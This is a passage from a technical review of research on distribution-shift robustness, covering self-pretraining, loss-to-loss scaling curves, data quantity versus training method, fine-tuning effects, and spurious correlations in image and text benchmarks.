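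Most of their experiments used a small ELECTRA model with 14 million parameters. ELECTRA is a variation on BERT in which a helper network fills in hidden words and the main network learns to spot which guesses are wrong. The table shows accuracies for four of the ten datasets and includes a control model pretrained on a random piece of Wikipedia the same size as the task's own text.

| Task | Size of the text | No pretraining | Own text | Equal amount of Wikipedia | Books and Wikipedia |
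|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 27 MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 65 MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 139 MB | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 1,427 MB | 93.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |

Krishna and colleagues measured the benefit of self-pretraining as a share of the usual benefit:

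(self-pretrained − no pretraining) / (standard pretraining − no pretraining).

Self-pretraining, which uses only the task's own training text, gave on average 104% of the benefit of standard pretraining and beat it on seven of the ten datasets. With RoBERTa's architecture and objective, it did better on five of the ten. It gave only 77% of the usual benefit on MNLI and 78% on a question-answering task. For RoBERTa, the share fell to about 40% on a test of everyday common sense and on a task of finding names in text, so outside text does help on some tasks.

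Self-pretraining uses little unique text but still involves a lot of training. ELECTRA trained for a million steps, with 128 sequences of 128 tokens in each step, or about 16 billion tokens in total. At roughly four bytes per token, MNLI's 65 megabytes contain about 16 million tokens, so the model was trained on the full dataset around a thousand times.

Krishna and colleagues did not measure performance under distribution shift. In the experiment they call "out-of-distribution", they pretrained a model on one dataset, then fine-tuned and tested it on another, so the fine-tuning data matched the test data. In 88% of these pairings, the model got more than half of the usual benefit of pretraining. This shows that the pretrained network is useful for other tasks, not that its accuracy holds up when the test data change.

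Models with equal accuracy on the standard test may still differ in robustness. When a self-pretrained model and a standard one were compared on MNLI, exactly one of the two was correct on 14.8% of examples, compared with about 7% for two models of the same kind. The self-pretrained and standard models had evidently learned different things, which could affect their accuracy under a distribution shift.

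Miller and colleagues' argument for the linear trend implies that self-pretraining should not raise effective robustness, because the task's own text contains no information about the coming shift. But the argument concerns simple linear classifiers, and a different objective might still favour features that happen to stay predictive under many shifts. One could test this by self-pretraining a model on IMDb's film reviews, fine-tuning it on the same reviews, and evaluating it on SST-2, where the BERT and GloVe models of 2020 differed clearly.

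The ImageNet comparisons above resemble this experiment because DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE learn from the same images later used for fine-tuning. At ordinary size, they were no more robust than a well-trained supervised network. If the same holds for text, self-pretraining would give BERT-like accuracy without much of BERT's robustness.

### Which changes move the curve

The most extensive evidence against an effect of the training method comes from language models that predict the next token. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined what determines how well such models carry over from general text to specific tasks. It compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

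They trained Llama and Mamba models from scratch, with up to about 420 million parameters. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a compressed running memory of the text instead of comparing each word directly with earlier ones. The pretraining text was FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (more general web text) or The Pile without its copyrighted parts. They also included published GPT, Llama and Mamba models, some of them much larger.

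Instead of accuracy, they recorded loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the right text. For general text, this means the words that actually come next. For a benchmark question, it means the correct answer. The two losses follow a shifted power law:

L_task ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task.

E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that models of one design could reach on each kind of data after unlimited training on a given corpus. K and κ are constants that set the height and steepness of the curve. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line,

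ln(L_task − E_task) ≈ ln K + κ · ln(L_text − E_text),

which plays the same role as the linear trend for image classifiers. If κ is 1, for example, halving the avoidable part of the loss on general text also halves it on the task.

To find the two lower limits, the researchers first fitted each loss to a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β.

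As N and D grow, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only E. They then fitted K and κ, usually to 200 to 800 checkpoints per configuration.

An intervention changes one setting and retrains the model from scratch. If the new checkpoints fall on the old curve, the change may speed up learning, but it does not alter the task loss at a given loss on general text. If they form a new curve, the change affects how learning from general text carries over to the task. Training longer on the same corpus only moved models along their curve.

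Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, with an area of 0.22 between the old and new curves. Changing the architecture, model size, context length (how much text the model reads at once) or optimizer settings gave an area of only 0.02, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gave 0.01.

The individual losses make the contrast more concrete. These models have about 420 million parameters and had each processed about 8 billion tokens.

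| Model and corpus | General text, average of five corpora | Five tasks, average | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story endings (HellaSwag) | Practical questions (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

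The two Llama models do equally well on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has a much lower average loss on the tasks. Switching from Llama to Mamba has a far smaller effect.

Over four fifths of the difference between the two Llama models comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The model trained on C4 does slightly better on story endings and practical questions. FineWeb-Edu therefore seems to help mostly with exams, which resemble educational web pages. This looks more like exposure to the test domain than a general gain in robustness.

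### Limits of the evidence from the curves

Some changes to the method did seem to matter. The published FineWeb models fell clearly off the curves of the newly trained models, even though they shared the same architecture and pretraining data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, but did not test this. They also cite work in which adding layers gradually during training changed how loss on text translates into accuracy on tasks.

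The position of a curve also depends on which text is used as the reference. The main graphs use loss on FineWeb-Edu for every model, which favors models trained on it. Llama's loss there was 2.90 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 3.29 after training on C4. Shi and colleagues found that a similar choice between ImageNet and YFCC could reverse which models looked more robust. The choice of reference is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the training data, because the effect remained when Mayilvahanan and colleagues used C4 as the reference, and the averages in the table cover five corpora. But it could affect how far apart the curves are.

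Other researchers disagree about how regular such curves are. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for each task, whether they trained on repeated text or paraphrases of it. This supports the finding that model size matters little. It also shows that some changes to the data do not move the curve, since paraphrasing changes the wording but adds few new topics.

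However, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results on how task performance changes with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely. A power law can fit the losses well even when accuracy does not improve smoothly, so it may be a poor guide to accuracy. For example, Mamba's loss on one set of difficult science questions followed the power law, although its accuracy never rose above chance.

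A larger gap is that the study does not measure effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that they lacked paired ID and OOD datasets, so they compared general text with ordinary benchmarks. Moving from IMDb to SST-2 changes the kind of review but keeps the task the same, whereas moving from web text to exam questions changes both the text and the task. The results are therefore good evidence about what carries over from pretraining to a range of tasks, but only indirect evidence about robustness to a distribution shift within one task.

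### The step from word vectors to contextual encoders

At first sight, these findings conflict with the token-count comparison, in which BERT was more robust than models using GloVe despite much less text.

The results do not conflict, because the studies compared different methods. Llama, Mamba and GPT combine words in different ways, but all three compute a representation of each word from its context, learn by predicting the next token, and use the entire pretrained network to answer a question. The study comparing them therefore covers differences among contextual models, but not the step from fixed word vectors to contextual models. It also doesn't cover a change of objective, such as from predicting the next word to filling in hidden ones.

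The move from GloVe to BERT could therefore have made models more robust even if most later changes of architecture did not. Once a model can represent a sentence, its training data may matter more than its architecture.

Krishna and colleagues' result on PAWS shows how much the layers above the word vectors can contribute. The sentences in each PAWS pair share most of their words but often differ in word order, so word vectors alone are little help in identifying paraphrases. Without pretraining, the small ELECTRA model scored 50%, no better than chance. After pretraining only on the task's own sentences, it scored 97.5%. A network that has already learned to combine words can evidently help more than billions of words of outside text. But these scores are again ID accuracy, and the network without pretraining did not start with GloVe vectors, so they do not directly test what made BERT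 robust. None of these studies ran a direct test, such as giving BERT's bottom-layer vectors to an LSTM.

### Data, size and method in 36 existing models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The comparison gives some idea of how much data, model size and training method matter in practice, though for a different kind of robustness. The attacks included random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and objects cut out and placed on strange backgrounds. The researchers also counted corrupted images and the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R as attacks. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images a model classified correctly before the change but got wrong after it.

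Each tenfold increase in training data went with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the average success rate. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters went with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models usually also train on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues then fitted both together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

With size taken into account, ten times more data lowers the success rate by only about half a point.

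That figure probably understates the value of data, because two closer comparisons in the same study show larger effects. Two CLIP models of the same size, trained on web datasets from the same family, had success rates of 27.1% with 400 million images and 24.3% with 2.5 billion. This is an improvement of 2.8 points, where the formula predicts 0.4. For BEiTv2, another image transformer, an extra round of training on ImageNet-21k lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, a drop of 5.3 points where the formula predicts half a point. However, the extra data may also have been of a more useful kind.

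Some models trained on relatively little data did very well. The largest DINOv2 model, trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, came close but used about 155 times as many images. Many CLIP models did worse than their amount of data would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of web data. But DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training objective, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of careful selection from that of the training method.

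The average success rate was 34.3% for supervised models, 28.4% for self-supervised ones and 27.9% for contrastive ones such as CLIP. Success rates varied so much within each group that the researchers consider the effect of the training method limited. In their abstract, however, they list training objectives among the factors that matter more than scale, which fits poorly with this result.

The models differ in data, size, objective and architecture, so this isn't a controlled experiment, and most of the attacks are synthetic. The study gives reason to doubt that data quantity alone explains robustness, but it can't establish how much the training method contributes to robustness on natural shifts.

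A more recent survey suggests a larger role for architecture and objective. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the weights of 116 published models that predict how much accuracy each model loses under a shift. A single statistic for all the models worked poorly, with an average correlation of 0.245. Choosing a separate statistic for each combination of architecture and objective raised the correlation to 0.824, and the direction of the relationship sometimes reversed between combinations.

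Bae and colleagues conclude that architecture and objective together shape a model's robustness. However, each of their 15 groups has only 5 to 16 models, and choosing the best statistic for each group makes a high correlation easier to find. Some groups, such as models of human language and models of proteins, share an architecture and an objective and differ only in their data. The best statistic or its direction still changed between these groups, so the pattern also depends on the data. A statistic that ranks models within a group also cannot show which group's training method makes models more robust.

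## Why studies disagree about quantity

Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size as a cause of CLIP's robustness, while Ramanujan and colleagues concluded that the amount of pretraining data is the main influence on robustness. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first rests on experiments that shrank the task's own dataset and the second on experiments that shrank a separate pretraining set. The studies also differ in whether they fine-tune the models and in which accuracy they use as a reference.

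### Shrinking the task's own dataset

Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, from half of the training set down to a thirty-second, or about 40,000 images. Networks trained on fewer images were less accurate, but they stayed on the linear trend for ImageNetV2, so their effective robustness did not change. Training networks on only 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes, and testing them all on the 125 classes they shared, gave the same result.

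Miller and colleagues extended this to other tasks. They trained models on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set. Neural networks and much simpler classifiers all fell on one line, which accounted for 99% of the variation in OOD scores (R² = 0.99). They also trained models on subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 images from a set of 76,863 satellite images and tested them on images from later years, with R² above 0.99. In a third task, estimating the position of rendered objects against unfamiliar textures, extra training images also moved models along the line.

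Extra images from outside the task's dataset can have the same effect as more images from within it. One model in the study's collection had also trained on images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger dataset that CIFAR-10 was drawn from, and it fell exactly on the CIFAR-10 line. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had helped select the extra images, which may have filtered out anything unlike CIFAR-10.

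Taori and colleagues point out that they used only random subsets and no dataset larger than ImageNet. Extra data might improve robustness only once accuracy on the original test is nearly saturated.

The choice of tests is another limitation. Nguyen and colleagues compared six web sources, and ImageNetV2 was the shift on which all six gave the same trend, so it is a poor test for effects of training data. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, even networks pretrained on ImageNet stay on the ordinary line after fine-tuning. Pretraining does raise the trend on iWildCam, but Miller and colleagues did not shrink the training set there, though their Gaussian argument gives a reason to expect the same result. The rule also depends on a normal linear trend, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy labels and irrelevant features can together reverse that trend.

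### Shrinking a separate pretraining set

Existing models trained with extra data show no simple effect of quantity. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for a network that used JFT's 300 million images in training. Another network trained on JFT had −0.23. These models differ in many ways besides the amount of data.

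Ramanujan et al. and Andreassen et al. ran controlled experiments in which they shrank only the pretraining set and kept the task's own dataset the same. The table compares these with the other main studies.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Use of the model | Test | Effect of more data on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNet, from 1/32 to all of it | Source of the images | Trained only on the task | ImageNetV2 | None |
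| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and satellite images, from 1,000 upwards | Source of the images | Trained only on the task | CIFAR-10.2, later satellite images | None |
| Andreassen and colleagues | Share of JFT | Source, number of pretraining steps | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | Higher peak, then a plateau |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | 5,000 to 150,000 photographs | Source, classes, number of passes | Fine-tuned on iWildCam | New camera traps | Higher trend |
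| Ramanujan and colleagues | 10 to 100 million LAION pairs | Source, number of steps | Zero-shot | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch | None visible |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 15 or 30 million pairs | Equal parts of YFCC and LAION | Zero-shot | ImageNet-R | Almost none |

Andreassen and colleagues compare their result with that of Taori and colleagues and suggest that dataset size matters only when the extra data come from a different distribution. This fits the theory that pretraining helps by supplying information about the shift that the task's own data lack. Their suggestion reconciles the first four rows of the table but not the last two, because LAION and YFCC also differ from ImageNet and adding more of them had no visible effect.

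### What fine-tuning changes

The same pretrained network can look robust or ordinary depending on whether researchers fine-tune it. Miller and colleagues used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the networks fell on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift as networks trained only on CIFAR-10. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning and matched ImageNet's classes to CIFAR-10's, the networks were above the line. Anyone who looked only at the fine-tuned networks would conclude that the pretraining data did nothing for robustness.

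Andreassen and colleagues tracked robustness during fine-tuning by testing networks after every pass through the data. In pretrained networks, effective robustness peaked and then fell while accuracy was still rising on both the ID and OOD tests. Networks without pretraining had no comparable peak. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large network pretrained on JFT had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

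The benefit of a larger share of JFT is therefore clear only around the peak. The decline also affects comparisons with CLIP. The researchers applied a JFT network to ImageNet without fine-tuning, again by matching classes. On ImageNet, it was about 5 points less accurate than the best zero-shot CLIP model, but it had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2. So some of CLIP's apparent advantage over older pretrained classifiers comes from comparing a zero-shot model with fine-tuned ones.

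It isn't clear why the robustness fades. The network forgets some of what it learned in pretraining, but reducing this forgetting did not preserve any more effective robustness. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% while it learned CIFAR-10, but only to 63% when the researchers mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak in effective robustness than using the 5,000 easiest, but both gave lower accuracy than 5,000 random images.

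The decline isn't universal either, since Ramanujan and colleagues found none on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues did find that the trend there changed with weight decay, a fine-tuning setting that keeps a network's parameters small. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning and found similar OOD robustness for all except linear probing, which trains only a new output layer. Linear probing scored 61% and full fine-tuning 73%. These percentages aren't measured relative to a baseline trend, so the gap may simply mean that full fine-tuning produced more accurate models.

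The mathematical model that Nguyen and colleagues built for mixed sources suggests why quantity could matter after fine-tuning but not in zero-shot use. In that model, the number of examples from a single source cancels out, and only the proportions of a mixture affect the trend. A zero-shot model has learned from one source. A fine-tuned model has learned from two, and the share of the pretraining set is

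w = n_pre / (n_pre + n_task).

For iWildCam, n_task is 129,809, so the share is 4% with 5,000 pretraining images, 16% with 25,000, 54% with 150,000, 91% with all of ImageNet and above 99.9% with 400 million. This resembles the actual results, in which 5,000 images gave no benefit, 25,000 gave a clear one, and pretraining on more images than ImageNet contains gave no visible further benefit.

The resemblance could be a coincidence. Nguyen and colleagues did not apply their model to fine-tuning, in which a network learns from the two datasets in sequence and the second probably has more influence. If that influence grew with every pass over the second dataset, robustness on iWildCam should have declined during fine-tuning, but it did not.

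### The choice of reference

Shi and colleagues object to ImageNet as the only reference for models that did not train on it, and their alternative needs one ID test set for each training source. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so the researchers matched captions to the names of ImageNet classes and held out some of the matching images as a test set. The plane that predicts OOD accuracy from the two ID accuracies, x and y, is

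logit β(x, y) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

To fit the weights, they trained models on each source, on subsets of each source and on mixtures of the two. The method could in principle take more than two references, but this would require training more models.

The table shows the average effective robustness, in points, of CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs.

| Test set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
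|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |

The averages in the last column are close to zero partly because the LAION models were used to fit the plane. But the plane also fits far better than a line. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with one reference to 0.982 with two. For published LAION models that were not used in the fit, average effective robustness also fell, from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

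Models trained on different amounts of LAION data lie close to the same plane, so more LAION images seem to move a model within that plane, just as more ImageNet images move it along the line. This extends the subsampling result to web data, at least up to 15 million image-text pairs.

However, the second reference may remove too much. LAION contains many drawings, so a test set made from it probably does too. A model that has learned to recognize drawings would score higher on both the LAION test set and ImageNet-Sketch, and the correction would subtract a real ability. Shi and colleagues assume that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD tests, and they acknowledge that "OOD" test sets may be more familiar to models with very large pretraining sets.

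Their objection has less force against the iWildCam experiments, because every network trained on iWildCam before the test. But small differences between trends are hard to judge on iWildCam because the baseline is a loose fit. For networks without pretraining, Miller and colleagues report an R² of only 0.54, compared with 0.98 for satellite images.

Studies can also disagree because some compare trend lines and others measure effective robustness in percentage points. In a made-up example, the baseline is logit(acc_OOD) = logit(acc_ID) − 2, and a family of pretrained models lies on a higher line, logit(acc_OOD) = logit(acc_ID) − 0.5. At 20% ID accuracy, the pretrained model scores 13% under shift and the baseline 3%, so effective robustness is 10 points. At 60% ID accuracy, they score 48% and 17%, so it is 31 points. If more data raises ID accuracy from 20% to 60%, effective robustness about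 triples even though the pretrained line has not moved. Andreassen and colleagues report percentage points and Nguyen and colleagues compare lines, so their conclusions about the same models could differ.

### Which claims are compatible

More images from the task's own source can leave effective robustness unchanged, while more images from another source raise it after fine-tuning. CLIP's zero-shot trend does not change between 10 and 100 million pairs, which is consistent with networks pretrained on 25,000 photographs being less robust on iWildCam than networks pretrained on a million.

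These claims conflict only when stated more broadly than the evidence supports. Shrinking ImageNet does not show that pretraining set size is irrelevant, and the iWildCam results do not show that quantity is the main influence on zero-shot models or on networks pretrained on far more data than ImageNet.

It is still unclear whether fine-tuning or scale explains the difference between the zero-shot and fine-tuned results. Ramanujan and colleagues found a clear effect with at most about a million images and a null result with at least 10 million.

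One experiment could separate the two, and Andreassen and colleagues already had most of what it requires, including networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT and a way to match its classes to ImageNet's. Researchers would pretrain the same architecture on random subsets of JFT, from 25,000 images to all 300 million, for long enough to make full use of each subset. They would then test every network zero-shot and after each pass of fine-tuning on ImageNet, and compare whole trends instead of single scores. ObjectNet and ImageNet-R would be the best tests because models keep some effective robustness on them after fine-tuning. Held-out JFT images could serve as the second reference.

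If only the fine-tuned trends rose with the size of the subset, quantity would matter because it helps a network keep its robustness through fine-tuning. If both kinds of trend rose up to about a million images and then levelled off, scale would explain the disagreement. If both kept rising to 300 million, quantity would matter in its own right, and the zero-shot studies would have missed its effect because they compared too narrow a range of sizes.

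## Which distribution shifts pretraining helps with

The measured benefit of pretraining varies between tests partly because pretraining can help very little with some distribution shifts. The same fine-tuned models can be well above the usual trend on ImageNet-Sketch and almost exactly on it on ImageNetV2. A general explanation of why pretraining makes models robust also has to explain why it often has no such effect.

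In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry propose as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate, which means handling inputs unlike any in the task's training data, but does not correct a bias in those data. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using only daytime photographs and then has to classify photographs taken at night. Pretraining could help, because it may already have taught the model to ignore the lighting. Suppose instead that 90% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that the test data reverse these proportions. The test data contain no new kind of picture, because the training data already included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, but a model that relies on the setting will do badly, and by their rule pretraining won't prevent this.

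They call a shift in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the task's own data, as with the cats and dogs that change places. They call it out-of-support if some could not have, as with the photographs taken at night.

### What fine-tuning leaves alone

Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the results and predicts y = 1 or y = −1 from the sign of the total, w·x. Training minimizes the loss

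L(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x)))

by taking small steps against its gradient, which is

−Σ y·x / (1 + e^(y(w·x))).

This gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can move the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. If all the inputs lie in a subspace W, the weights at the end of training are

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W).

Here w* depends only on the task data, and w_init denotes the initial weights. Pretraining can influence the result only through w_init, so it matters only for inputs that lie partly outside W.

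In the cats and dogs example, one feature might be the shine of an animal's eyes in a camera flash. It is zero in every daytime photograph, so training never changes its weight. A random starting weight could push every night-time picture towards "cat", while a pretrained model might start with a weight of zero and classify the animal by its ears. The indoor setting, however, varies in the task data, so those data determine its weight, and the model ends up relying on it equally whatever the starting weight.

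Miller and colleagues argued that a model can leave the linear trend only if it has information about the shift it will face. According to the theorem, fine-tuning must also preserve that information.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum and that training continues until it gets there. No minimum exists if the classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, and engineers usually stop fine-tuning early. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a CLIP model fine-tuned with a low learning rate or few passes through the data kept substantial effective robustness, even on an in-support shift. But its accuracy was generally lower on both the standard and the shifted test. These results resemble the peak and decline that Andreassen and colleagues saw during fine-tuning.

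Weight decay could also erase what a model learned in pretraining, because it shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those that the task data don't affect. That may be why this setting changed the trend on iWildCam.

### Tints and upside-down pictures

To test the rule on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four artificial shifts from ImageNet.

| Shift | Task data | Test data | Type |
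|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half the images have a colour tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | Every image has a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes supply 20% of the images | The same 500 classes supply 80% | In-support |
| New tint | No tint | Every image has a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright images | Upside-down images | Out-of-support |

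The researchers trained a vision transformer from scratch on each version of the task data and used its accuracies at different stages of training to fit a baseline trend. Then they fine-tuned two pretrained transformers of the same size, CLIP and AugReg, in up to three ways. The pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on the two in-support shifts and a substantial amount on the two out-of-support ones.

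Varying the strength of the bias hardly changed this result, except that pretraining did give some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. The researchers suggest that random tints were then so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, and that the pretrained models learned more from the few examples that had them.

Natural shifts are harder to classify, because a set of sketches may include some that look nearly like photographs. The researchers trained a network to distinguish ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set, and used its outputs to estimate how likely each test image was to come from each source. They counted an image as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted set. By this standard, only 162 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch and 588 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R were in-support.

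In both test sets, the average effective robustness of 55 pretrained models was much higher on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. Out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. When the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images, the difference shrank but was still large.

ImageNetV2 fits the rule less well. The network classed 8,080 of its 10,000 images as out-of-support, yet pretraining barely helped with them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images still look much like ImageNet's but are harder, so the models' failures on them have little to do with extrapolation. That is plausible, since Recht and colleagues' experiments also suggested that the images are harder. But it makes the rule hard to refute, because whenever pretraining fails to help with unfamiliar images, a defender of the rule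 can say that extrapolation was not the problem.

The rule also doesn't explain where the ability to extrapolate comes from. "Extrapolation" here means going beyond the fine-tuning data, so a CLIP model that does well on sketches may only be using what it learned from other sketches in pretraining.

Pretraining can even make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 mostly ignored them. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

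### Sixty-four photographs against all of CelebA

If pretraining lets a model extrapolate, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with the task of recognizing blond hair. In these photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well by treating "male" as a sign of "not blond". The researchers divided the photographs into blond women, other women, blond men and other men, and measured each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

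A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness by this measure. The researchers also made a dataset of 64 images by taking 32 photographs of women and adding a copy of each with the hair digitally changed from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. They kept only the edits within the hair, so nothing else in the images could be used to predict hair color. When fine-tuned on these 64 images instead, the same CLIP model had both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the dataset contained no men.

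Networks trained from scratch on edited images were also robust, but they needed many more edited images to approach the same accuracy. The pretrained model was better at applying to men what it had learned from women, which supports the idea that pretraining helped it extrapolate. A simpler set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

The result is less surprising because the CLIP model already had some ability to do the task. It started as a zero-shot classifier that compared each photograph with the words "blond" and "non-blond", so the 64 images may have done little more than adjust it. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging over 32 small datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, which someone with only 64 images could not do. The experiment still shows that a large biased dataset can do more harm than a small clean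 one.

### Learning from the exceptions in text

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied how pretrained models deal with two misleading patterns in text. In MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it usually does follow if the two share most of their words. HANS is a test set built to break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", even though every word of the second sentence is in the first.

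The other pattern comes from QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. When both questions in a pair have exactly the same words, they are usually paraphrases. The PAWS test set contains pairs that have the same words but aren't paraphrases, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

The table gives accuracies in percent. Guessing would give about 50% on HANS.

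| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, from scratch | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS but not reliably on PAWS, where BERT Base did worse than the same network without pretraining. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT, scored higher on HANS by 11.6 points for the Base models and 5.7 for the Large ones. On PAWS, RoBERTa scored 6.5 points higher for Base and 0.6 lower for Large, with a lot of variation between training runs. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training procedure, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the extra text.

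Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were learning from exceptions in the task data. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples, or about one in 540, the second sentence does not follow from the first even though the first contains all its words. To test this, they removed examples in which the second sentence does not follow, starting with those whose two sentences share the most words.

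Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as the exceptions were removed. Removing 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 examples, left most of the pretrained models close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. RoBERTa Large held up slightly better than the others as the exceptions became scarcer, which is weak evidence that more pretraining or a larger network reduces the number of exceptions a model needs.

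The researchers didn't repeat the removal experiment with PAWS. To find out why the 247 PAWS-type exceptions in QQP didn't help as much, they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and only approached 90% with all the examples. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complicated grammar. A few hundred exceptions are apparently enough for models to learn the simpler HANS pattern but not the harder PAWS one.

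Exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. An engineer who stops fine-tuning when ordinary accuracy stops improving will lose some of the benefit. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by contrast, Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness fades with longer fine-tuning. The useful information for those image tasks came from pretraining, whereas part of what a model needs for HANS is in the fine-tuning data.

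### How far the two accounts agree

Tu and colleagues write that pretraining does not let a model extrapolate to patterns that are absent from the task data, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that pretraining helps specifically with extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues still consider the two results compatible. In their view, a pretrained model can extrapolate from a few exceptions to many, which gives limited protection without removing the underlying bias. Their experiment with tints showed the same thing when exceptions were rare.

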